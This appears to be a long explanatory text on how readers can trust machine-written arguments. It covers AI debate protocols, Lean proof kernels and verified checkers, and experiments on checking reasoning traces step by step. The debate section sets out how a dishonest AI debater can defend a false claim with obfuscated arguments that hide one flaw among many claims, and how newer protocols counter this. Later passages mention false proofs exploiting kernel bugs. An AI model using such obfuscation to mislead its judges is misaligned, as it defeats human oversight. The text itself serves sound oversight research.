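In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a more basic problem, which they encountered when people debated physics questions under similar rules. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. Such arguments are now called obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is vastly harder. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X, apart from 1 and itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could find a factor by repeatedly dividing the range. Since he can't, he can only object at random, and will usually choose a claim that is true.

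They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The defender chooses any claim A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false, whether or not A is true. Defending each of them the same way produces four claims, still with exactly one false. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, all needed to support F, and 300 random checks would find the false one about 0.03% of the time.

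Honest arguments can be long and fragile too, so dismissing all long arguments as obfuscated wouldn't help. Whether an argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater tells the judge that it is probably sound and the other says that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

A judge might be able to recognise the RSA trick, since testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. But Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in the physics arguments. A reader of their work suggested a further debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. However, an expert may suspect an argument because of long experience with similar problems and be unable to turn that experience into steps a lay judge can follow.

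They concluded that a debate can be trusted only if a random search would also find the flaw. The argument would have to be either short enough for that or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. The debaters could write out their arguments in full for a program to check, but only if the arguments were short enough. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described obfuscated arguments as a subject of active research.

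### The prover-estimator protocol

Two months later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. In it, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim under discussion into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability for each combination of them being true or false.
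3. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

In each round before the last, the protocol compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the one that follows from his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction of the bet and loses if they differ in the other direction. The last round uses the human's judgement instead. The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who loses early can more than recover once Bob's estimates have to match the truth.

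An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob can't tell which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true, but states that one is false and that the main claim therefore fails. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, and the human then judges that subclaim directly. Nine times out of ten it is true and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw doesn't help her.

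The protocol works for honest provers only if the argument has a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the main claim changes is at most ρε. For the drug report, with two thirds of the trials favourable, ρ is 4. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the breakdown is stable at every level, honesty earns an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy Alice might use, some strategy for Bob ensures that:

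Alice's average payoff ≤ P(Alice's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Wrong answers therefore lower the maximum Alice can expect to earn. This limit holds whether or not the argument is stable, so the protocol doesn't reward obfuscation, though it may reject a true claim whose argument is unstable.

The guarantee applies only on average over many questions, so a particular answer can still be wrong. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find such a strategy some other way.

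In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revised version of the theorem because the original definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used the separate probability of each subclaim. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Why fragile arguments remain expensive

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob checks ρ, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in them. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even estimate how likely each is to be true.

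If Alice's current claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. After d levels, the chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check directly is at least 1/ρᵈ. For example, an argument with three levels and 99 subclaims under each claim, where a two-thirds majority of subclaims decides each claim, would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. Since ρ is at most 4, one run would have at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer, and 200 runs would catch it more than 95% of the time. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each system whatever the other does.

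This doesn't help with deductive arguments. If all q subclaims must be true, one false subclaim overturns the conclusion, so ρ equals q and the protocol needs about as many runs as there are claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which gives answers but can't be inspected. Their count includes the judgements Bob needs to find the flaw, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result about a judge who reads only 23 bits.

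The PCP theorem avoids this limit because a formal proof has explicit rules that its author can build into the encoding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division, using formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### What the checker has to trust

| Method | What the checker examines | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
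| Probabilistically checkable proof | A few random bits of an encoded proof | That the formal statement means what it seems to mean, and that the author fixed the text before the checker chose where to look |
| Interactive proof | Answers to random questions, and one value calculated directly | That the formula describes the right problem, and that the prover couldn't predict the questions |
| Debate | One disputed claim at the end of a path | The judge's own verdict on that claim, and the opposing system's ability and incentive to expose errors |

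A probabilistically checkable proof or an interactive proof requires no trust in the machine that produced the argument, because its guarantee holds even if that machine does everything possible to deceive the checker. Debate can handle claims with no formal statement, but the judge has to rely on a second machine. Chen and colleagues doubt that it is realistic to assume two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. Two copies of the same model might also make the same mistake, in which case neither would challenge it.

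The newer protocols require less of this second machine. In the 2018 version, Bob had to find the flaw. In the prover-estimator version he only has to give good probabilities, and in the latest one he only has to follow sampling instructions. But the newer protocols also require honest provers to find arguments that can tolerate errors, and some true conclusions may have no such argument.

Training raises a further doubt, because a theorem about ideal debaters is useful only if real ones behave similarly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory. A council that used debate would want evidence that its own systems had learned to expose false claims, including those that are hard to refute.

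For the bridge report, debate has the advantage that it can reach a leaf. Bob could challenge the claim that an inspector examined the girder, and the engineer could settle it by phoning the inspector. But if both systems have seen only the record, Bob has no particular reason to doubt it. An estimator could still give the record a low probability of being genuine if it had learned that models often invent such records.

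## Logic: how a proof checker ends the regress

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so readers don't need to sample it or stage a debate about it. This puts foundationalism into practice. The axioms are the leaves of the justification graph, each step applies a rule, and a small program called the kernel checks whether the rule was applied correctly.

### From three lines of Lean to the kernel

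This Lean proof chains two conditionals together:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h₁ : p → q) (h₂ : q → r) (hp : p) : r := by
  apply h₂
  exact h₁ hp
```

The first line states the theorem. For any propositions p, q and r, given a proof h₁ that p implies q, a proof h₂ that q implies r, and a proof hp of p, the conclusion is r. The second line is an instruction to use h₂, which leaves q to prove, and the third proves q by applying h₁ to hp. The elaborator, a part of Lean outside the kernel, carries out these instructions and produces a proof term, a single expression containing the whole proof:

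```
fun p q r h₁ h₂ hp => h₂ (h₁ hp)
```

In Lean, a proposition is a type, like "whole number" or "list" in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is a value of that type. A proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To check a proof, the kernel therefore checks types. Using the rules in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it works outwards from the innermost brackets:

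1. The first line of the source gives hp the type p.
2. h₁ needs a value of type p. The kernel compares this with the type of hp, finds a match, and gives h₁ hp the type q.
3. h₂ needs a value of type q and has one, so h₂ (h₁ hp) has the type r.
4. The kernel puts the six variables back, which turns r into "for all p, q and r, if p implies q, q implies r, and p holds, then r". This matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

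If the term were h₂ hp, the kernel would compare q with p and reject the term, even if a bug in the elaborator had let the mistake through.

A term may refer to other theorems by name, but only to those the kernel has already accepted, so no theorem can support itself, even indirectly. Lean lets programmers write `unsafe def y : Nat := y`, which defines a number y as itself, but it doesn't allow such definitions in proofs, where they would amount to arguing "p because p".

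Suppose p is the claim that both sensor readings on the bridge have risen, q that the girder is losing stiffness, and r that the bridge should close. The kernel confirms that r follows from the three assumptions. But the assumptions are leaves of the proof, and the kernel doesn't check whether they are true, so it can't detect a problem such as a loose gauge.

The steps raise a regress of their own, which Lewis Carroll turned into a story in 1895. A tortoise accepts p and "p implies q", but won't accept q without the further premise that if both are true, so is q. Given that premise, it asks for another linking all three to q, and so on. A proof checker avoids this because it applies its rules instead of treating them as premises. Andrej Bauer defends a similar idea on the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), arguing that computation needs no independent justification, since people must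 be able to manipulate symbols before they can do any logic. This explains how the regress stops, but it doesn't show that the rules are good, since a program could just as easily apply the invalid rule "p implies q, and q, therefore p".

The axioms are at least easy to find, because a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those it inherits from other theorems. The list also shows when a proof is unfinished, because Lean records any gap as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard axioms, none of which the three-line proof uses. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, like 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock.

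### Two ways to protect a kernel

In the 1970s system LCF, Robin Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. As Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, other code can obtain a theorem only by calling one of a few trusted functions, which carry out the rules of inference. One function might take the theorem "p implies q" and the theorem p, and return the theorem q. Milner designed the programming language ML to stop any other code from creating a theorem. The system doesn't have to keep the proof, because a theorem can exist only if the rules produced it. Isabelle and HOL Light, two widely used proof assistants, follow this design.

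Lean and the older proof assistant Rocq produce a proof term that other programs can recheck. They therefore meet the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. The software that searches for a proof can be as complicated as its developers like, provided it produces a term in a simple language that a small program can check. According to the Rocq manual, users can then use elaborate plug-ins to find proofs without having to trust them.

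Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case the first one breaks down. Stored proofs use a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He wrote this in July 2026, just after a false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel had also passed nanoda, a separate checker.

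Paulson also objects that the kernels of such systems contain too much. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which are defined by how their members are constructed. The whole numbers are an example, since each is either 0 or one more than another whole number. Isabelle and HOL Light instead derive such types from a few principles. This takes much more work, but the derivations are outside the kernel, so they can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". The bug in Lean's kernel was in its treatment of inductive types.

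Two days later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, made the case for proof terms in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The false proof had needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and the current version of nanoda no longer had its bug. An AI system then found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura also argued that the kernel must be able to reject bad terms on its own, without relying on the elaborator not to build them, because an attacker can bypass the elaborator, for instance by writing Lean's compiled files directly.

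These results weaken Paulson's claim about the record, although they came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from proofs that people had submitted. His point about size still holds, and a system with a very small kernel could export its proofs too. Exported proofs are particularly useful when a machine is the author. They are only data, so the reader can check them without running the author's code, which rechecking an LCF-style proof normally requires.

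### What a reader still has to trust

With formal checking, the reader doesn't have to trust the proof's author. A language model might have found the proof by luck, or written a reasoning trace that misdescribes how it found it, but neither would affect whether the kernel accepts the proof. The reader still has to trust the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the check to establish what it appears to establish.

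| Part of the trusted base | What could be wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and rules | They could lead to a contradiction | A proof that they are consistent if some other theory is |
| Kernel | A bug could let a bad step through | Other checkers, or a proof about the kernel |
| Compiler and code libraries | They could make the kernel run incorrectly, for example when it multiplies large numbers | Checkers in several programming languages |
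| Operating system and hardware | A fault or an intruder could change the result | Repeating the check on other machines |
| Formal statement | It could differ from what readers think it means | People who read it and every definition it uses |

*Type Checking in Lean 4* compares several checkers to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. Someone who runs all of them has to trust only that the area where all the circles overlap contains no flaw.

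### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena gives four questions to ask before relying on a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote.

A formal statement may not match the informal one it is meant to express. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly, but a statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions is much harder to check. The company Axiom has a machine-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the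 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a coherentist argument inside a foundationalist system. It has some force, because if the definitions left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it, assuming Lean is consistent. But a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow could make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake. As the Lean Language Reference notes, Lean can't show that a proved statement is the intended one.

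Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because compiling it means running it, and machine-written code could in theory delete files.

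**Does the code prove that statement?** A file can display a familiar theorem but prove a different one, because the code changes a definition the theorem depends on or replaces a symbol with one that looks the same. To use Lean's *Comparator*, the reader writes the statement without a proof in a separate file. The program then compares every definition behind that statement with those in the submitted code, and checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.

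Even this can let a useless answer through if the challenge leaves part of the statement blank. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". Someone could answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and give a valid one-line proof. The documentation therefore requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

The usual way to test whether a proof depends on a kernel bug is to export it and run several checkers on the copy. A reader who wants more than agreement among programs needs evidence that the checkers are correct.

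### What Gödel's theorem rules out

An obvious way to get that evidence would be to prove in Lean that Lean never proves anything false. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that such a proof isn't available. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. Let Con(T) be the statement that no proof in T ends in a contradiction. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

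If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to Lean's logic, which includes far more than basic arithmetic. If a checker accepts every valid Lean proof and never accepts a false statement, Lean's logic must be consistent. So if Lean is consistent, proving in Lean that a checker has both properties requires an assumption that Lean can't prove. Even without Gödel's theorem, a proof in Lean that needed no such assumption would give little reason to trust the checker, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

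Gödel's theorem still allows two useful kinds of proof. One shows that a program follows Lean's rules correctly, without showing that the rules are consistent. The other shows that the rules are consistent if some other theory is. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes Carneiro's earlier proof of the second kind for Lean's logic. That proof assumes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the existence of certain extremely large infinite sets. Lean's developers later added features that the proof doesn't fully cover.

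Any proof about a theory has to use some theory. *what if peano is inconsistent* (2011) describes a talk on a supposed proof that several weak theories were inconsistent, which left the writer wondering what theory the speaker had used. For consistency proofs, the question leads to an unhelpful regress. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so proving it takes a theory with further assumptions, and that theory can't prove its own consistency either. If each theory includes the one before it, each is at least as likely to be inconsistent as the last.

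As with Sosa's beliefs about perfect numbers, each claim follows from the next, but the chain alone gives no reason to believe any of them. Mathematicians have to stop at a theory they trust for other reasons.

### A kernel with a proof of its own

Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, wanted a better-supported checker after AI models became good at finding bugs in existing checkers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says he first tried to build a "verifying" checker, which would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic. Whenever it found that a term e had the type t, it would also prove that the set representing e was a member of the set representing t. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but he abandoned it because the extra proofs made it too slow to be practical.

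His next checker, con-leche, is "verified", meaning that a single proof covers every run. That proof gives general grounds for trusting the process, which BonJour thought reliabilists needed, whereas a "verifying" checker would have given separate grounds for each result.

Con-leche is written in Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote both the program and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model represents each type by a set and each value by a member of that set. It represents the proposition False, which stands for a contradiction, by the empty set, so a proof of False would have to be a member of a set with no members.

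Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent if the set theory behind the model is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the result is conditional. Con-leche is still fast, checking the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Consistency is weaker than truth. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", since otherwise ZFC would prove its own consistency. But for some theorems, consistency is enough to guarantee that what is proved is true. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be four numbers that broke it, and Lean could confirm this by calculation. A consistent system that can do such calculations therefore can't prove Fermat's Last Theorem unless it is true. The same goes for the Riemann hypothesis, because it is equivalent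 to the claim that every whole number passes a certain finite check.

### Trusting the compiler

Con-leche's proof is about its source code, which a compiler has to translate before a computer can run it. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson showed why reading source code isn't enough. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so programmers use the old version to build the new one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. When it compiled its own source code, it put both alterations into the new version. Each new compiler would still contain the alterations even after an attacker removed every trace of them from the source code.

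David Wheeler developed a remedy that uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The program from step 1 will contain different machine code from the suspect compiler, because a different compiler made it. But if both programs are faithful to the source, they should behave identically, so step 2 should reproduce the suspect compiler exactly. This assumes the suspect was built by compiling its own source and that compiling the same code always gives the same result. A match is strong evidence that the suspect has no hidden alterations, unless the second compiler contains the same ones.

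Con-ron applies a similar idea to proof checking. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove in Lean that the Rust version follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler or supporting libraries is very unlikely to also exist in Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels probably doesn't depend on such a bug. Breitner compares the kernels' verdicts rather than programs, as Wheeler does, but both methods rely on two compilers not failing in the same way. Wheeler's method can't show that the source code is correct, which is the purpose of con-leche's proof.

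Con-leche and con-ron aren't fully independent. Lean programs normally pass through a C compiler based on LLVM, a set of tools for producing machine code, and Rust's standard compiler also uses LLVM. A fault in LLVM could therefore affect both kernels. Both also rely on con-leche's consistency proof, so if that proof is wrong, their agreement is no evidence that the logic is sound.

### Circle, regress or foundation

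The official kernel supports con-leche, and con-leche then checks proofs that the official kernel has also accepted. This looks circular, but the support runs in one direction:

official kernel is right about the consistency proof → con-leche is consistent → con-leche's verdicts deserve trust

Using con-leche to check its own consistency proof, and counting the verdict as support for that proof, would be circular, because a kernel that accepts bad proofs might well accept a bad proof about itself. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, another checker written in Lean, can check its own source code, which is a useful test but gives little reason to trust the checker.

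Con-leche relies on the official kernel to be right about only one proof, the consistency proof, instead of every proof that anyone submits. The consistency proof is public, and people can check it with other kernels. A false proof designed to exploit a bug in the official kernel will fool con-leche only if con-leche has a flaw too. A language model wrote the consistency proof, which could itself exploit a kernel bug, but Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

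Someone could next ask for a proof that the official kernel is correct, then for a proof that whatever checked that proof is correct. Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel, and De Moura expects Carneiro and others to finish verifying it within months. But a person can stop once another reason would make too little difference to matter, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue about endless chains of reasons.

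The arrangement is therefore foundationalist, but its starting points aren't self-evident. One is the consistency of set theory, which people trust largely because mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. Another is that the official kernel handled one proof correctly, which is supported by testing, years of use and people reading the code. Sextus could still object that these starting points might be wrong. But they are few, a reader can state them exactly, and most of modern mathematics already depends on the first. A machine-written report, by contrast, may introduce new assumptions on every page.

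Other checkers strengthen this foundation if their mistakes are independent. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection, but some share code or ideas. Lean4Lean's treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel, along with the bug behind the false proof of July 2026.

Suppose a false proof has a 2% chance of getting past each checker because of a programming mistake, independently of the others, and a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them because of a flaw in Lean's logic. These figures are invented, but they show how much agreement can achieve:

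| Number of checkers | Chance that the false proof passes them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.101% |
| 36 | 0.1% |

With three checkers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the logic they share. Con-leche's consistency proof addresses that risk directly, unlike a 37th unverified checker.

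## Experiments on checking reasoning traces step by step

Most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, which a proof assistant's kernel can't check. Another language model usually checks them instead, and only experiments can show how often it is right.

Early work used process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, credit Hunter Lightman and colleagues with showing in 2023 that this is more reliable than scoring only the final answer. ProcessBench, a common test from 2024, consists of solutions to maths problems in which people marked the first wrong step.

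### Judging each step on sound claims only

An early error in a trace can mislead a checker about every later step. If step 4 is wrong and step 5 follows from it, step 5 looks fine. Weiqiu You, Anton Xue and colleagues designed the ARES method to prevent this in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025). ARES separates base claims, which come with the question and count as given, from derived claims, which the model added. In the bridge report, the two sensor readings and the inspection record are base claims. The loss of stiffness, the weakened girder and the recommendation to close are derived claims.

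ARES relies on an entailment model, which takes some premises and a further claim, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. In the experiments this was usually a language model that chose one of seven labels, from "very unlikely" (0) to "very likely" (1). The procedure has five stages:

1. Keep each base claim with a set probability, 0.95 in the main experiments.
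2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the kept claims support the first derived claim.
3. Keep that claim with a probability equal to its rating, and otherwise drop it.
4. Rate the next derived claim using only the claims kept so far, and continue to the end of the trace.
5. Repeat the whole run many times. Each claim's score is its average rating.

Suppose the entailment model rates the loss of stiffness at 0.9 and the weakened girder at 0.8. It rates the recommendation at 0.95 if both of those claims are available, 0.4 if only one is, and 0.05 if neither is. If every run keeps all the base claims, the recommendation's score is:

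0.72 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.79

A checker that treated both earlier claims as true would have given it a score of 0.95. ARES counts any claim that scores below a cut-off as an error. The cut-off comes from traces whose errors are already known, so anyone applying ARES to a new kind of argument first needs some labelled examples.

Two of the four test datasets, PRMBench and DeltaBench, contain fairly natural reasoning. You et al. built the other two to control how errors spread. ClaimTrees consists of chains of abstract rules, such as "from H3, derive AZ". One necessary rule is missing, which makes every claim from that point on unsound. CaptainCookRecipes similarly leaves an ingredient out of cooking instructions. The table shows macro-F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. An F1 score combines the share of a method's verdicts that are right with the share of relevant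 claims it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound claims, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | ARES | Each claim judged on all earlier claims | Each claim judged on base claims only | Whole trace judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.484 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.589 | 0.530 |

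ARES has its biggest lead on ClaimTrees. With chains of up to 50 steps, it scored at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. In one example, a step used a missing rule, and the next step depended on that step. The method that judges each claim on all earlier claims gave the first step 0 and the second 1, while ARES gave both 0. On the more natural traces, at least one simpler method did about as well as ARES. You et al. attribute this to errors spreading less in those traces and to annotators not always marking inherited errors.

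### What the guarantee covers

ARES comes with a theorem about how many runs it needs. For a trace with m derived claims, take

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is then within ε of its exact value. For ten derived claims, with ε and δ both 0.1, 265 runs are enough. The proof adds up the chances of a bad estimate for each claim, much as Adams's bound adds up uncertainties, so the claims don't have to be independent.

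The "exact value" is the entailment model's average rating over all possible combinations of kept claims, weighted by each combination's probability. The theorem therefore holds for any entailment model, even one that rates every claim 1. Such a model would give a nonsensical trace perfect scores with no sampling error. Extra runs bring the estimate closer to the model's average rating but don't correct errors in the ratings themselves.

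The results depended heavily on how well the model judged each claim. When You and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the smaller Qwen3-4B, which often accepted whatever claim came next, the score on DeltaBench fell from 0.708 to 0.498, even though the theorem still applied.

The theorem also takes the base claims as given. A reader who doubts the inspection record can assign it a low starting probability, but nothing in ARES would raise that doubt. The theorem's guarantee is useful to someone who already has evidence that the entailment model judges similar steps well and that the base claims are true.

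### Finding the premises of a step

A checker may also do better if it first identifies which earlier steps each step uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models name each step's premises, then check the step's logic against those premises alone and its arithmetic separately. A program then traced the resulting justification graph and marked every valid step that depended on a bad one as an inherited error.

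They tested this on maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and a manual check of 71 samples found problems with four premise labels and five error labels. On school-level problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises. Its accuracy at classifying steps rose from 68.5% when it was given the whole preceding text to 79.8% when it was given only the premises it had identified. In solutions with wrong answers, the same change raised the share of inherited errors it identified from 13% to 45%.

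Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but 65% in solutions with natural errors. ARES did best on errors that its designers had planted, so its results on ClaimTrees may overstate how well it works on ordinary traces.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to check reasoning steps. A language model translates a step's premises, background assumptions and conclusion into formal logic, and the solver tests whether the premises contradict the denial of the conclusion. If they do, the conclusion follows. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, Gemini 2.5 answered 79% of the problems correctly, but 76% of its steps failed the check. Some of those steps may have been valid, because the translation can be wrong or the solver can return no definite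 result. When LogicTrack made the model redo weak steps, the failure rate fell to 28%, while accuracy barely changed, at 78%.

A step often fails such a test because it leaves something obvious unstated, such as "a father is a parent". In *VeriCoT* (2025), a language model proposes the missing premises, and a solver discards any that contradict what is already established. This makes ordinary arguments checkable, but it can also make a bad step valid by adding a false premise. For example, the prediction of Fred's death from his palm becomes valid with the premise that people with short lifelines die soon, so someone still has to judge whether each added premise is true.

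### Finding the first wrong step

A checker that works forwards reports the first step that looks wrong, but the actual error may be much earlier. In a medical trace, an early decision can point towards the wrong diagnosis while every later step remains medically plausible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, therefore check whether the text before a step supports it and whether the step can support the next one. When they find an inconsistency, they list up to five steps that might have caused it and rewrite each in turn to see whether the inconsistency goes away.

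On school-level maths solutions from ProcessBench, this method identified the exact first error in 68% to 81% of faulty traces, depending on the language model. On medical traces with planted errors, the figure was only 27% to 42%, and false alarms were common. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the method wrongly found errors in about half of the sound medical traces.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a harder maths test built from strong models' solutions to recent olympiad problems. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or rests on one. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well models check 200 of these solutions, which average about nine steps, four of them wrong. Their main measure balances the share of wrong steps a model catches against the share of correct steps it passes. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

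Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps. Suppose half of a model's solutions contain one wrong step and the rest contain none. If a checker with that catch rate reports no errors, the chance that the solution is sound rises from 50% to about 73%. This is much weaker evidence than a proof assistant's kernel accepting a formal proof.

### How errors are spread through long traces

The product rule, which multiplies each step's chance of being right, assumes that errors are independent. Wang, Singh and colleagues provide data for a rough test. They collected 1,920 solutions to 30 competition problems by the model Nemotron 3 Super, averaging 154 steps each. A jury of other models flagged 8,711 of the 295,453 steps, or about 3%. The jury found nothing worse than a trivial fault in 54% of the traces, whereas only about 1% of average-length traces would have no flags if flags were independent.

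One mistake can lead to several flagged steps, which explains part of the gap. But the jury reported only about 1.8 separate mistakes per trace, and even if these had fallen at random, about 17% of traces would have been clean. Some problems are also harder than others, so mistakes cluster in the attempts at those. The flags are the jury's opinions and will include errors, but the gap is too large for independence to be a good assumption here.

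This clustering helps readers who can check only a sample of steps. The 877 flagged traces averaged about ten flagged steps each. Someone who reads 30 random steps of a 154-step trace has an 89% chance of reading at least one bad step if there are ten, but only a 19% chance if there is one. To catch the error, the reader must also recognise that the step is bad.

Errors may also be more common at some points in a trace than at others. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) records AI systems carrying out scientific tasks, and 116 of its runs contained an error. In 68% of those runs, the first error came at the first step. The test's design partly explains this, because the first step was usually a call to an outside tool. Even so, a single error rate for all steps would describe these runs badly.

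The error rate per step also depends on what counts as a step. Wang, Singh and colleagues mostly divided the text at paragraph breaks, and longer steps would have given a higher rate. A reader therefore can't use this experiment's 3% in the product rule for a trace divided differently.

Longer arguments are harder for checkers too. Wang, Yang and colleagues varied the size of an arithmetic task in which half the traces contained a planted error. Their method scored 98% at size 2, 94% at size 4, 80% at size 6 and 57% at size 8. A checker's performance on short traces may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on long ones.

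### Trying again after a mistake

Earlier research, which Wang, Yang and colleagues summarise, found that language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback. With feedback, they can do much better. Wang, Singh and colleagues had Nemotron 3 Super retry the 877 flagged traces, of which 57.6% already had the right answer. When they told the model only which steps were suspect, it got 71.2% right. When they also described each fault, it got 76.2% right, and only 18 of the 505 answers that had been right became wrong. Some of this improvement may come simply from the second attempt.

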